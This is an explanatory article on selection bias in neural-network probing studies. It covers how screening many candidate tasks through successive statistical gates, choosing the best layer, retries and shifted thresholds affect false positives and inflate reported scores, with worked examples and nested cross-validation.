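# Selection bias when a few probing tasks are chosen by successive statistical gates

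## What is a probing task, and why are tasks screened before they are reported?

A probe is a small model, usually a linear classifier, trained to predict some property of an input from a neural network's activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it processes the input. If the probe predicts the property well on new examples, the activations carry information about it. A probing task is one property to predict, together with its labelled dataset. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that probing flourished from 2016 to 2019, and Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, counted it among the prominent ways of analysing language models.

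Studies often start with many candidate tasks, put them through a series of pass-or-fail checks, or gates, and report the few that pass them all as evidence of what the network represents. There are good reasons to screen tasks this way, but a task can pass a check by luck, and the more tasks a study tries, the more likely it is that at least one will.

### Training and scoring a probe

In one simple probing task, a probe classifies the main verb of a sentence as present or past tense. This is one of ten tasks about sentences that Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) built in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\*, vector*. They drew 100,000 sentences for training and 10,000 each for validation and testing, half in each tense. No main-verb form occurs in more than one of the three sets, so a probe cannot score well by memorising that "walked" is past.

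To run this task on a current language model, a researcher passes each sentence through the network, whose weights stay fixed, and saves the activations at one layer as a vector h. A linear probe then computes

ŷ = g(Wh + b),

where W and b are numbers that training adjusts until the predictions ŷ fit the training labels, and g turns the raw output into probabilities. The validation sentences serve for choices such as when to stop training, and the test sentences for the score. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026), which applies tasks from the 2018 collection layer by layer, follows this pattern: only the probe with the best validation accuracy over 15 passes through the data goes on to the test set.

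The score is usually accuracy or AUC, the area under the ROC curve (also written AUROC). *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains AUC as the likelihood that the probe rates a positive example above a negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

Neither number means much without a baseline. On the tense task, giving the same answer every time yields 50% accuracy. A classifier given only the length of the sentence gets 56.5%. One given only which words occur, with rarer words weighted more heavily (tf-idf), gets 77.7%, because the other verbs in a sentence tend to share the main verb's tense. A plain average of word vectors, which ignores word order, reaches 89.1%. The best of the sentence encoders that Conneau and colleagues trained reaches 91.5%, which is 41.5 points above chance and 2.4 points above the averaged vectors.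 Representational signal means information beyond what the stated baselines explain, so its size depends on which baselines the researchers include. Even a large signal shows only that the information is present. As Barez and colleagues point out, later layers may never use it, and a low score may mean only that the probe was too simple to extract it.

### Why researchers try many tasks, layers and models

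The best place to probe a model is hard to guess. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, ran more than 144,000 probe evaluations on vision and language models, taking activations from eight points inside each layer. For the vision models, the output of a whole layer, which is what researchers usually probe, gave the best score in only 5.9% of 270 combinations of model and dataset. Probing at the best place instead of the end of the final layer raised scores by up to 10 percentage points. They present these best-of scores as upper bounds, which can be found only by looking at the test results.

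Probes also take little compute. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, fitted 2,150 of them in about 35 minutes on ordinary processors. Once the activations are on disk, testing one more property or layer takes almost no extra work, so the list of candidates grows.

That list can be hard to reconstruct afterwards. Kantamneni and colleagues used 113 datasets numbered from 5 to 163, with 46 numbers missing because they had collected the datasets for other purposes and discarded some. The gaps do little harm there because they were comparing probing methods. In a study claiming that a network represents certain properties, however, the candidate pool would include any discarded task that the researchers had tested at the first gate, even if they never reported it.

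### Chance, power and error rates

Suppose the tense probe gets 59 of 100 test sentences right. The null hypothesis is that the signal is absent, so the probe's true accuracy is 50%. A task for which this hypothesis is true is called a null task. The p-value is the probability that a null task would score at least as high as the observed score. For 59 out of 100, it is about 0.044, which is below the common cutoff of 0.05, so the task passes. A null task that passes is a false positive, and at this cutoff about one null task in twenty passes.

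Power is the probability that a task with real signal passes. If the probe's true accuracy is 55%, a test detects the signal about 24% of the time with 100 sentences and about 93% of the time with 1,000.

Coin-flip arithmetic does not suit every score or dataset, so researchers often use a permutation test instead. They shuffle the labels, retrain and score the probe, and repeat this many times to see what scores chance alone produces. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a probe that predicts how a 70-billion-parameter language model responds to a prompt. From layer 16 onward, the probe's accuracy beat all 200 shuffled runs, which gives a p-value of 1/201, or about 0.005. The number of shuffles limits how small the p-value can be. With 20 shuffles, it cannot fall below 1/21, or about 0.048.

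With many tasks, researchers also need error rates for the whole collection. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive among all the tests. For 20 independent null tasks at a cutoff of 0.05, it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the tasks declared positive. Suppose a pool holds 80 null tasks and 20 real ones, and the tests have a power of 0.8 at the same cutoff. About 4 null tasks and 16 real ones pass, so roughly a fifth of the positives are false.

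### Gates on the task and its labels

A typical sequence has five gates. The first two are quality gates, which researchers can settle before training a probe. They check that the network can do the task at all and that the labels are sound. The other three are signal gates, which test the probe's score. The probe must beat chance, beat a simpler baseline, and keep working on data of a different kind.

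A competence check is useful because a failed probe is hard to interpret when the network cannot do the task. Sion dropped one model at this stage because it chose correctly in only 9 of 16 trials, below the required 70%. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) probed a model that could not do its task. They described four to six moves of an ant on a grid and had a 0.6-billion-parameter model judge whether a stated final position was right. The model could not keep track of the moves, and the probe's AUC was only 0.58.

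A network can answer badly and still be capable of the task, though. The same small model judged 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them valid, and answered "yes" every time. Its accuracy was therefore 50%, but a probe on its activations reached an AUC of 0.96. In *FactoryBench* (2026), a model reported a fault in every episode of machine data and scored 0.37, against 0.83 for a probe. A competence gate based on raw answers would have rejected both tasks. A better gate would use the difference between the model's output scores for "yes" and "no". In Villuri and colleagues' experiments, that difference had an AUC of 0.89 on the logical conclusions and 0.54 on the long ant paths, so it separates the task the model had solved from the one it had not.

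Labels need screening because a probe can learn their errors. Conneau and colleagues took their tense labels from an automatic parser. One of them checked 200 test sentences by hand and found that 85% were labelled correctly. The best encoder scored 91.5%, higher than the accuracy of the labels themselves. It had been trained to produce the same parser's output, and Conneau and colleagues think its high score is probably an artefact of learning the parser's mistakes too. Villuri and colleagues met a similar problem when models wrote their own conclusions. Labels based on keyword matching depended partly on surface features of the answers. This was enough to create an apparent probe signal, which persisted when they applied the probe to new material.

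Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) set a numerical threshold for this gate in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*. They compared three measures of a model's confidence across five models and six sets of questions, giving 30 cells: the confidence the model states, a probe on its activations, and the agreement among ten sampled answers. They fixed four gates in a dated protocol before seeing results. The grading gate required 95% agreement between human and automatic grades. In a human audit of 200 answers, about 50 for each of four grading methods, the grades agreed on 195, or 97.5%, and the study went ahead.

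Agreement was 97.5% overall, but all five disagreements came from the grader for symbolic mathematics. Its agreement was therefore 90%, and it would have failed a 95% bar applied to each method separately. The audit also concerned whether answers were right or wrong, whereas the probes in this study predicted whether sampled answers would disagree with one another, so the 97.5% supports the study's accuracy figures more directly than its probe results. Ghosh and colleagues chose not to use a competence gate. They kept all 30 cells and recorded which ones had a pilot accuracy between 25% and 80%, so readers can see the whole candidate pool.

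A dataset can also be too small to be worth probing. Common probing datasets ranged from hundreds of items to more than 100,000 when Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) wrote *On the data requirements of probing*, and they knew of no quantitative method for choosing a size. Their method starts with a pilot study of two set-ups on one task, such as two encoders with the same kind of probe. The researcher enters half the difference between the two scores into a bound from learning theory, which limits how far a trained probe is likely to fall short of the best possible one. The researcher then solves for the recommended number of training examples.

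Zhu and colleagues then measured power by simulation, with a target of 0.8. On the tense task, they compared BERT, a language model whose vectors depend on context, with GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors. A test set of 1,024 sentences was too small to tell them apart reliably, but 4,096 sentences were enough. The bound was very cautious, since every recommendation for this comparison exceeded 150,000 training sentences when about 16,000 were enough. It also covers only two set-ups on the same task, so it doesn't directly apply to screening a pool of different tasks. The underlying problem is worse there, because the same gate may have very different power for a task with 100 test items than for one with 10,000.

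### Gates on the probe's score

A signal gate necessarily favours lucky scores, because null tasks pass it only when chance raises their scores. A quality gate cannot introduce this bias if researchers apply it before training any probes, because there are no scores yet.

Beating chance is the lowest of these bars. Researchers often compare a probe with a baseline classifier that sees only the text. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) requires its probe for moral content to beat a tf-idf classifier by at least 10 percentage points. *From Behavior to Mechanism* uses a more demanding baseline, the same kind of probe on a 1-billion-parameter model that had never produced the responses in question. That probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.72, compared with a peak of 0.87 for the probe on the large model, so much of what looked like knowledge of the large model's behaviour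 was available from the prompts. Control tasks replace the labels with random ones to test how much a probe can learn by itself.

The generalisation gate checks whether a probe still works on data from other sources, where it can lose most of its margin over the baseline. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) tested probes that predict language learners' proficiency, using a measure of agreement between ordered grades where 1 is perfect. The average score fell from 0.587 on texts like the training data to 0.379 on other collections, and the margin over the baseline fell from 0.141 to 0.043.

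Ghosh and colleagues combined several requirements in a single probe gate. At some depth in the network, the probe had to reach an AUC of 0.65 and beat both 20 label shuffles and a tf-idf classifier given only the question. At the bottom of the network, where the final token contains nothing specific to the question, the probe's AUC had to be within 0.10 of chance. They dropped one cell because its AUC there was 0.634.

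In a follow-up at 21 depths, 24 cells passed. But the gate only required the probe to beat the text classifier at one or more depths, while the study's main claim concerned the earliest depth at which the probe becomes informative. At that depth, the probe failed to beat the text classifier in 12 of the 24 cells. Two of the 24 had not passed in the original run, which tried only five depths. For one of these, the gate used 16 items and the final test used 12, and the probe's AUC on the final test was 0.33, worse than guessing. Ghosh and colleagues advise treating that cell as noise.

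## Do more gates produce more false positives?

Adding gates doesn't produce more false positives, provided that a task must pass every gate and that the results don't change the gates themselves. Each added gate can then only remove tasks, so the number of false positives from a given candidate pool falls or stays the same. However, the final p-value is misleading if someone reads it as though the researchers had tried only that one task. A null task may have reached the final test because chance raised its earlier score, and the same chance variation may also raise its score in the final test.

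### Forty tasks and two gates

Suppose a study starts with 40 candidate tasks, of which 4 have real signal and 36 are null. Each gate passes 5% of null tasks and has 80% power. After one gate, an average of 36 × 0.05 = 1.8 null tasks and 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 real ones remain, so more than a third of the remaining tasks are false positives. If the tasks' results are independent, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95³⁶, or 84%.

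We can now add a second gate with the same error rate and power. If the two gates are independent, a lucky pass at one doesn't make a lucky pass at the other more likely, so the probabilities multiply. A null task passes both with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and a real task with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. On average, about 0.09 null tasks and 2.6 real ones survive, and the probability that at least one null task survives drops to 9%.

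In *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025) derive the same rule for any number of independent medical tests when a diagnosis requires all of them to be positive. They also show that testing in sequence gives the same final result as running every test on everyone, but with less work. In the example, about 5 tasks reach the second gate, so the study runs about 45 tests instead of 80.

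At the other extreme, the second gate repeats the first test on the same data. Every task that passed once passes again, leaving on average 1.8 null tasks and 3.2 real ones, and the chance of at least one false survivor is still 84%. The researchers can truthfully report that each survivor passed two gates, even though the second gate removed no false positives.

### Gates that share their luck

Most pairs of gates lie between these extremes. A gate that compares a probe with shuffled labels and a gate that compares it with a text classifier may both use the probe's predictions on the same test sentences. If the probe scores well on those sentences by chance, it is more likely to pass both gates.

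The probability that a null task passes both gates can be written as the product of the two pass rates plus a covariance term. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs* uses this form for a blood test and a faecal test used in sequence on sheep. The gates are independent when the covariance is zero, but more null tasks pass both gates than the product alone would predict if it is positive.

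The size of the effect is easy to calculate if the two test statistics follow a normal distribution and each gate has a one-sided cutoff of 1.645, which gives the 5% error rate. The table uses the same correlation between the gates for null and real tasks. The false share is the expected number of null survivors divided by the expected total number of survivors.

| Relation between the two gates | Chance that a null task passes the second gate after passing the first | Null survivors | Real survivors | False share | Chance of at least one false survivor |
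|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5% | 0.09 | 2.6 | 3% | 9% |
| Correlation 0.5 | 24% | 0.44 | 2.7 | 14% | 36% |
| Correlation 0.9 | 64% | 1.1 | 3.0 | 28% | 69% |
| Same test, same data | 100% | 1.8 | 3.2 | 36% | 84% |

Gates with a correlation of 0.5 let through nearly five times as many null tasks as independent gates would. In *Efficacy assessment in trials of complex and rare diseases*, Dickson, Durrant and colleagues (2026) simulated drug trials with two outcomes per patient, generating 10,000 datasets per scenario. When the drug did nothing and each outcome had a 5% chance of a false positive, both outcomes came out positive 3% of the time at a correlation of 0.9 and 0.7% of the time at 0.4. These rates are close to the 3.2% and 0.9% calculated from a bivariate normal distribution.

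If researchers don't know how the gates depend on each other, they can use the Boole–Fréchet inequalities, which Böttcher and colleagues apply to combined medical tests. These bound the probability that two events both happen, given only the probability of each. In the example, between 0 and 1.8 null tasks and between 2.4 and 3.2 real ones pass both gates. Two gates therefore produce at most as many false positives as a single gate.

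The figure of 0.09 is also correct only if all 36 null tasks lack the signal that each gate tests for, and gates often test for different things. Suppose a property can be predicted from the words in a sentence, and the activations add nothing to that. A probe for this property beats chance, so it will usually pass a gate that requires only this. It is null at a gate that requires it to beat a text classifier, so it has a 5% chance of passing there. If all 36 tasks were like this, and the chance gate passed every one, the two gates together would leave 1.8 false survivors on average, even if the gates were independent.

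Dickson and colleagues also simulated this situation, using a drug that affected only one of two outcomes correlated at 0.9. The test for the real effect was positive in 87% of datasets, the test for the absent effect was positive in 5%, and both were positive in 5%.

Roger Berger proved in 1982 that if each test has level α, requiring every test to pass keeps the overall error rate at or below α. *Familial inference* (2022) uses this result for a related kind of test. The general guarantee for a set of gates at level α is therefore α, not α multiplied by itself. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) applies the same logic to trials in which a drug must succeed on every main outcome, where the number of outcomes doesn't inflate the error rate because there is only one path to success.

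Dickson and colleagues at the consultancy Pentara think this standard is too strict. They calculate that two outcomes with a correlation of 0.3 could each use a two-sided cutoff of 0.219 and still give a combined error rate of 0.025. The FDA rejects such looser cutoffs because they weaken the evidence on each outcome. The FDA's position looks right for probing, because under the looser cutoff a task that easily beats chance but has no signal beyond the text would pass the text gate about 11% of the time.

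### Overall error and selective error

The table contains two error rates that are easy to confuse. The first is the probability that a null task passes every gate. It is 0.25% for independent gates and 5% when the second gate repeats the first, and it never exceeds 5%. The second, the selective error rate, is the probability that a null task passes the final gate given that it reached that gate. It ranges from 5% for independent gates to 100% when the second gate repeats the first.

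If the gates are independent, a null task would rarely get a p-value as low as 0.03 at the final gate, and readers will probably interpret the result this way. But if the final gate repeats an earlier test on the same data, every null task that reaches it has a p-value below 0.05, so p = 0.03 gives no reason to think that the task's effect is real.

A test can control its error rate overall but not among the occasions when someone runs it. *A Selective Approach to Internal Inference* (2015) illustrates this with a person who flips a coin, sees more heads than tails, and only then decides to test whether it favours heads. If the test has a 5% error rate, the person will wrongly claim that 5% of fair coins favour heads. But they run the test on only about half of all fair coins, the ones that came up mostly heads, so the error rate among the coins they test is about 10%.

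*Optimal Inference After Model Selection* (Fithian, Sun and Taylor, 2014) builds a theory of testing around this second rate. Its guiding principle is that "the answer must be valid, given that the question was asked." In its first example, scientists make many independent measurements, each with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. They follow up only those more than 1 away from zero, and claim an effect if the same measurement is more than 1.96 away from zero.

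A given null measurement still has a 5% chance of producing a false claim, since most null measurements never reach the test. About 16% of those that do reach it produce a false claim. Raising the cutoff from 1.96 to 2.41 brings that share back to 5%.

The same reasoning gives a fair cutoff for the repeated test in the 40-task example. A null task has a 5% chance of passing the first gate. The second gate must require a p-value below 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 so that only 5% of the null tasks that passed the first gate also pass the second. On average, 0.09 null tasks then survive, the same number as with two independent gates. However, only about 1.5 real tasks survive instead of 2.6, because the second test uses no new data.

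The effect also appears in regression results that researchers report only if an overall test is significant. In the simplest case, *Valid F-screening in linear regression* (2025) finds an error rate of 100% among the reported nulls.

The first gate matters even to someone who cares only about the final one. Guo and Romano (2017), in *Analysis of error control in large scale two-stage multiple hypothesis testing*, write that one cannot in general "forget" about the screening stage. The exception is when the screening score is independent of the final test score under the null hypothesis.

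A screen can use the same data as a later test without raising that test's false positive rate. Suppose many samples are each drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The screen adds up the squared values in each sample and keeps the samples with a large total. A t-test, which compares a sample's mean with its spread, is then run on those samples. If a sample's true mean is zero, the total gives no information about the t-statistic, so the t-test keeps its usual error rate after the screen. If the true mean isn't zero, the total and the t-statistic both tend to be large, so the screen tends to keep the samples with a real effect.

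Two gates can therefore use the same test sentences and still be independent for null tasks, but probe researchers would have to show that theirs are. They could shuffle the labels many times, run both gates on every shuffled dataset, and count how often a dataset that passes the first also passes the second. The final p-value is roughly accurate if that rate is close to 5%, but nearly uninformative if it is 64%, as in the table's third row. The same selection also tends to inflate the scores of the tasks that survive.

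### What does raise the number of false positives

A larger pool is the simplest cause. Komiyama and Maehara (2018), in *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking*, considered someone who has invented an algorithm that is no better than the old one, tries it on N datasets, and publishes the most favourable result. Their theorem gives the probability that this person can find a result with a p-value of α or less:

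1 − (1 − α)ᴺ.

Each dataset has a probability of 1 − α of giving no significant result. If the results are independent, the probability that none of the N datasets gives one is (1 − α)ᴺ, so the probability of having at least one to publish is 1 − (1 − α)ᴺ. At α = 0.05, the person is more likely than not to get a significant result with 14 datasets.

The formula applies equally to null probing tasks. With 36 null tasks, one gate gives an 84% chance of at least one false survivor. Two independent gates give the same chance with about 740, so adding a second gate doesn't reduce the risk if researchers also try twenty times as many tasks.

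Reporting more results doesn't solve the problem either. Komiyama and Maehara prove that someone who can choose almost half of a large collection of null results can still make the average of the chosen results look significant. Suppose a researcher tests 20 null tasks and reports the average of the best ten. On average, those ten are about 0.77 standard deviations above zero, and a test that ignores the selection counts an average above 0.52 as significant. Komiyama and Maehara also compared two classification methods on 66 real datasets. Gradient boosting beat logistic regression on most of them, but a biased choice of datasets was enough to support the opposite claim.

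False positives also become more common when a task can pass a gate in several ways. Adding a criterion to a gate makes it stricter if a task must score well on every criterion, but looser if a good score on any one is enough. The FDA guidance describes the same effect in drug trials, where each outcome usually has a 2.5% chance of falsely favouring the drug. If any one outcome can count as success, the chance of a false positive is about 7% with three independent outcomes and about 22% with ten. The increase can be smaller if the outcomes are correlated.

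The choice of layer is the most common source of this flexibility in probing. Suppose a researcher probes 12 layers and passes a task if its best layer has p < 0.05. If the layers were independent, a null task would pass with probability 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. On average, 16.5 of the 36 null tasks would pass, compared with 1.8 if the gate used one fixed layer. If a second, independent gate also took the best of 12 layers, an average of 7.6 null tasks would pass both.

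The true figure is lower, however, because neighbouring layers hold similar activations. If the test statistics at all 12 layers had pairwise correlations of 0.9, about 12% of null tasks would pass. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) provides some evidence that layers are alike. It compares probes at ten layers of three language models. From three-eighths of the way up the network, the AUC for each model and concept varied by at most 0.04 across those layers. But these concepts had strong signals, with average AUCs of about 0.96, so we can't tell from them how closely chance scores would agree across layers on a null task.

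A researcher can avoid the extra chances by choosing the layer on other data. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Character Information in Language Models* with probes for the spelling of words, such as their last letter. They divided 800 examples per task into three parts and, for each part, chose one of 12 layers using the other two parts. Taking the best layer instead would have raised accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. That increase is small compared with the signals they found, some of which were more than 0.3 above the baseline, but it could matter a good deal near a pass mark. On a yes-or-no task with 800 test examples, accuracy has a standard error of about 0.018, so an increase of 0.019 would let more than a quarter of null tasks through a 5% gate.

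A pass at the best layer also supports a weaker claim than a pass at a layer chosen in advance. Rubin (2026), in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*, explains that if any one of several significant results is enough to reject the combined null hypothesis, the researcher may conclude only that at least one of the individual null hypotheses is false, not which one. The probe gate that Ghosh and colleagues used for confidence signals has this structure, so even a sound pass shows only that the signal exists in at least one layer.

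Retries have a similar effect. If a researcher retries failed tasks once on fresh data, a null task has a 9.75% chance overall of passing. With a second retry, the chance is 14.3%, and about 5 of the 36 null tasks pass. *Is N-Hacking Ever OK?* simulates a milder version in which a laboratory with a non-significant result adds a few observations to its sample and tests again. This turns some true negatives into false positives. In a probing study, retrying with a new random seed or a new split of the same sentences would usually add fewer false positives than retrying on a fresh sample, because the attempts share data. Retries can only lengthen the list of selected tasks, unlike an extra gate, which retests the tasks that passed and can only shorten the list.

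Moving the threshold after seeing the results has the same effect as choosing a looser gate. If a promising task has a p-value of 0.08 and the researcher changes the cutoff to 0.10, each null task has a 10% chance of passing, and the expected number that pass rises from 1.8 to 3.6. The researcher may not think of this as a search, because each choice can seem reasonable by itself. In *The Statistical Crisis in Science* (American Scientist), Gelman and Loken point out that one general hypothesis often allows many choices of what to measure. For example, an effect of political context on arithmetic might appear only among men, or only for questions about health care. The hypothesis "the network represents tense" leaves just as many choices open, including the layer, the token and the baseline.

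Psychologists have studied such choices in the most detail. *False-positive psychology* (2011) used simulations and two real experiments to show that undisclosed flexibility in collecting and analysing data can greatly increase the false-positive rate. Stefan and Schönbrodt's *Big little lies* (2023) compiled 12 ways of exploiting this flexibility and simulated their effects.

A gate that keeps the best few tasks has no fixed pass mark, because the mark depends on the other tasks' scores. If it always keeps the best five, five tasks will survive even when none has any signal. Adding another gate before one like this can create a false positive. Suppose four tasks are real and have the highest scores, and the last gate keeps the best three. All three survivors are real. The researchers then add an earlier gate that requires the network to answer correctly, and it wrongly rejects two of the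 real tasks. The last gate still keeps three tasks, so one of them is now a null task.

### What each gate costs

Each independent gate also removes some real tasks. In the 40-task example, the expected number of real tasks left falls from 3.2 after one gate to 2.6 after two, 2.0 after three and 1.3 after five. With five gates, there is about a 20% chance that none of the four real tasks survives.

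Each added gate removes far fewer null tasks than the one before, while the number of real tasks it loses falls more slowly. The second gate removes 1.7 null tasks from the list and loses 0.64 real ones. A third removes fewer than 0.09 null tasks, because hardly any are left, and loses another 0.5 real ones. Unless the pool is much larger or the gates overlap heavily, the third gate mostly removes real tasks.

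Overlap reduces this loss, just as it reduces the protection against false positives. When the drug in Dickson and colleagues' simulation had the same real effect on both outcomes, both were positive in 83% of datasets at a correlation of 0.9 and in 77% at 0.4. A low-power gate misses many real effects at either correlation, since a task can't pass every gate more often than it passes the hardest one. With a correlation of 0.4 and different effects on the two outcomes, one test had 87% power and the other 51%, and both were positive in only 47% of datasets.

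Some gates remove real tasks without lowering the share of false positives. Suppose a minimum dataset size excludes half the tasks, and signal is equally common in large and small datasets. Applied after the first gate in the example, this minimum would leave 0.9 null tasks and 1.6 real ones, so 36% of the survivors would still be false positives. A gate lowers that share only if it rejects null tasks at a higher rate than real ones.

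More test data can make up for the lost power. The FDA guidance notes that two independent tests with 80% power each will both succeed only 64% of the time, and suggests about 90% power for each to keep their combined power at 80% or more. In the normal calculation used above, raising a gate's power from 80% to 90% takes nearly 40% more test examples. Each of five independent gates would need about 96% power to keep the combined power at 80%, which takes roughly 80% more examples per gate than 80% power does.

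## How much are the scores of surviving tasks overstated?

Any score on a limited number of test items depends partly on luck, so researchers who report tasks because they scored well tend to pick lucky ones. Selection optimism, also called the winner's curse, is the average amount by which this raises a reported score above the true one. It is a separate problem from false positives, because a study could report most of its scores too high even if every surviving task had real signal.

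The effect doesn't require any bias in the individual scores. In *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), Smith and Winkler show that someone who chooses the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if each estimate is right on average.

### The best of 40 null tasks

Suppose each probe answers 200 yes-or-no test items and has a true accuracy of 0.50. The standard error of its score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 0.035. A task chosen in advance will score 0.50 on average. If the researchers test 40 such tasks and report the highest score, that score will average

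0.50 + κ₄₀ × 0.035 ≈ 0.50 + 2.16 × 0.035 ≈ 0.58.

Here κ_K is the expected maximum of K independent standard normal draws, in the notation of *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026). A score of 0.58 on a single task chosen in advance would have a p-value of about 0.014.

The multiplier κ_K grows slowly with the number of options. It is 0.85 for 3 options, 1.63 for 12, 2.16 for 40 and 3.24 for 1,000, so even the best of 1,000 null tasks would score only about 0.61 on average. These values assume normally distributed scores, which is a good approximation with 200 items. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) proves an upper limit on the overstatement for independent scores of any distribution. For 40 options with equal standard errors, the limit is 4.4 standard errors, about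 twice the value for normally distributed scores.

### A real task that has to pass a gate

Now suppose a task has real signal and a true accuracy of 0.55, but the gate requires a score of at least 0.58. The task can pass only if luck adds at least 0.03. Let p be the true accuracy, σ the standard error and c the pass mark. The average score when the task passes is then

p + σ × φ(a) / (1 − Φ(a)), where a = (c − p) / σ.

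The formula gives the mean of a truncated normal distribution, which is a normal distribution with everything below the pass mark cut off. φ(a) is the height of the standard normal curve at a, and 1 − Φ(a), the area to the right of a, is the probability of passing. In the example, σ is 0.035 and a is 0.85, so φ(a) is 0.277 and the probability of passing is 0.197, or about one in five. The mean score when the task passes is then 0.55 + 0.035 × 0.277 / 0.197, or about 0.60. This makes its margin over chance look like about 10 points instead of 5.

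The same formula gives the results for other true accuracies, again with 200 items and a pass mark of 0.58.

| True accuracy | Chance of passing | Average score when the task passes | Average overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1% | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| 0.55 | 20% | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 0.60 | 72% | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| 0.65 | 98% | 0.65 | 0.002 |

The gate hardly changes the score of a strong task, because a strong task nearly always passes. Weaker tasks that pass all end up with similar scores. A reported 0.60 could easily come from a task with a true accuracy of 0.55 or 0.60. Null tasks rarely pass, but those that do also score close to 0.60.

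A stricter gate reduces false positives but increases the overstatement. If the researchers raise the pass mark to 0.60, the share of null tasks that pass falls from about 1% to 0.2%, but the task with a true accuracy of 0.55 now averages 0.62 when it passes. Adding a second gate with fresh test items doesn't remove the overstatement if the researchers report only tasks that pass both gates. When a task with a true accuracy of 0.55 passes two independent gates at 0.58, its score on each averages 0.60.

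### Choosing a layer

The same thing happens within a single task when a researcher probes many layers and reports the best, because the highest score is partly luck. With 200 test items and 12 layers, the best layer for a null task would average about 0.56 if the layers' scores were independent. If the scores had pairwise correlations of 0.9, it would average about 0.52, because most of the luck would raise or lower all the layers' scores together.

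Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured how much this choice matters for networks trained on EEG, which are recordings of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. They trained a probe at each stage of a network and chose the stage with the best score on validation data. They then compared its test score with the best test score at any stage. If M_test(s) is the test score at stage s, and ŝ is the stage chosen on validation data, their selection penalty is

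π = max over s of M_test(s) − M_test(ŝ).

They calculated π for six models on three datasets, with both trained and random weights, giving 36 cases. π averaged 0.034 and reached 0.191 in one case, which was enough to change some conclusions. In 9 of the 36 cases, an intermediate stage seemed to beat the network's output when they chose the stage by test score, but did worse by more than 0.01 when they chose it by validation score. For one model, a lead of 0.006 became a deficit of 0.139. In 11 cases, the intermediate stage still beat the output, by as much as 0.202.

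Part of the 0.034 probably has causes other than optimism. The penalty can never be negative, because it is measured from the highest test score of any stage. It also includes any real loss from using validation data to choose a stage that is actually worse, which is more likely if the validation and test recordings come from different people.

The penalty was much larger on the smallest dataset. It averaged about 0.075 on an Alzheimer's detection task with 159 test windows (five-second stretches of recording). On two tasks of recognising imagined movements, it averaged about 0.016 with 1,152 windows and 0.011 with 2,600. The 159 windows came from only four people, and windows from the same person tend to be alike, so they contained less independent information than 159 windows from different people would.

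### Nested cross-validation

Choosing the layer on validation data requires enough examples for separate training, validation and test sets. When the dataset is small, nested cross-validation can reuse it without choosing the layer and scoring it on the same examples.

Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, used it on 444 programming problems. The probe predicted whether a 4-billion-parameter language model's first attempt at a problem would pass its tests, using the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any code. Di Cicco had to choose among eight layers and five strengths of regularisation, a setting that keeps the probe's weights small. The procedure had four steps:

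1. Set aside a random 20% of the problems as the outer test set.
2. Divide the other 80% into five parts. For each combination of layer and regularisation strength, train the probe on four parts and score it on the fifth, rotating until each part has served once for scoring.
3. Take the combination with the best average score and retrain the probe on the full 80%.
4. Score this probe once on the outer test set.

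Di Cicco repeated all four steps for 50 random splits. The average AUC on the outer test sets was 0.881, compared with 0.657 for a baseline that used only prompt length. Each problem appeared in the outer test set of some splits and the training data of others, but within each split the test problems did not influence the choice of layer. *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010), the usual reference for this problem, shows that a selection score with a lot of random variation can itself cause overfitting, because researchers end up choosing settings that suit the noise.

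The result describes the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, not a particular layer. The procedure chose layer 30 in 16 of the 50 splits, layer 29 in 13, layer 33 in 8, and each of the other five layers at least twice. The layers performed similarly, with an average cross-validation AUC between 0.873 and 0.878 at every layer. Di Cicco gives a margin of ±0.008 for the 0.881, but this reflects variation between overlapping splits of the same 444 problems, and the uncertainty about new problems is larger.

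Nested cross-validation also corrects only for choices made inside the loop. If a researcher ran it on 40 different properties and reported the one with the highest score, that score would again be overstated. To correct for this, the researcher would have to include the choice of property in step 2 too.

A study with separate evaluation data doesn't need the outer loop. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) chooses one of 32 layers by cross-validation on the training data alone, then scores the probe on other datasets, so the choice of layer can't inflate those scores.

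### Studies that found little optimism

Taking the best layer raised the accuracy of Acharya and colleagues' spelling probes by only 0.001 to 0.019. They had decided in advance to restate their preliminary results if the average gain exceeded 0.03 and rose with the depth of the model, but neither happened. The gains are averages over 16 models, so the overstatement for a single model could be larger.

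Their comparison may also slightly underestimate the optimism, because they chose the layer for each third of the data using scores from probes trained partly on that third. Full nesting would have avoided this by training new probes to choose the layer.

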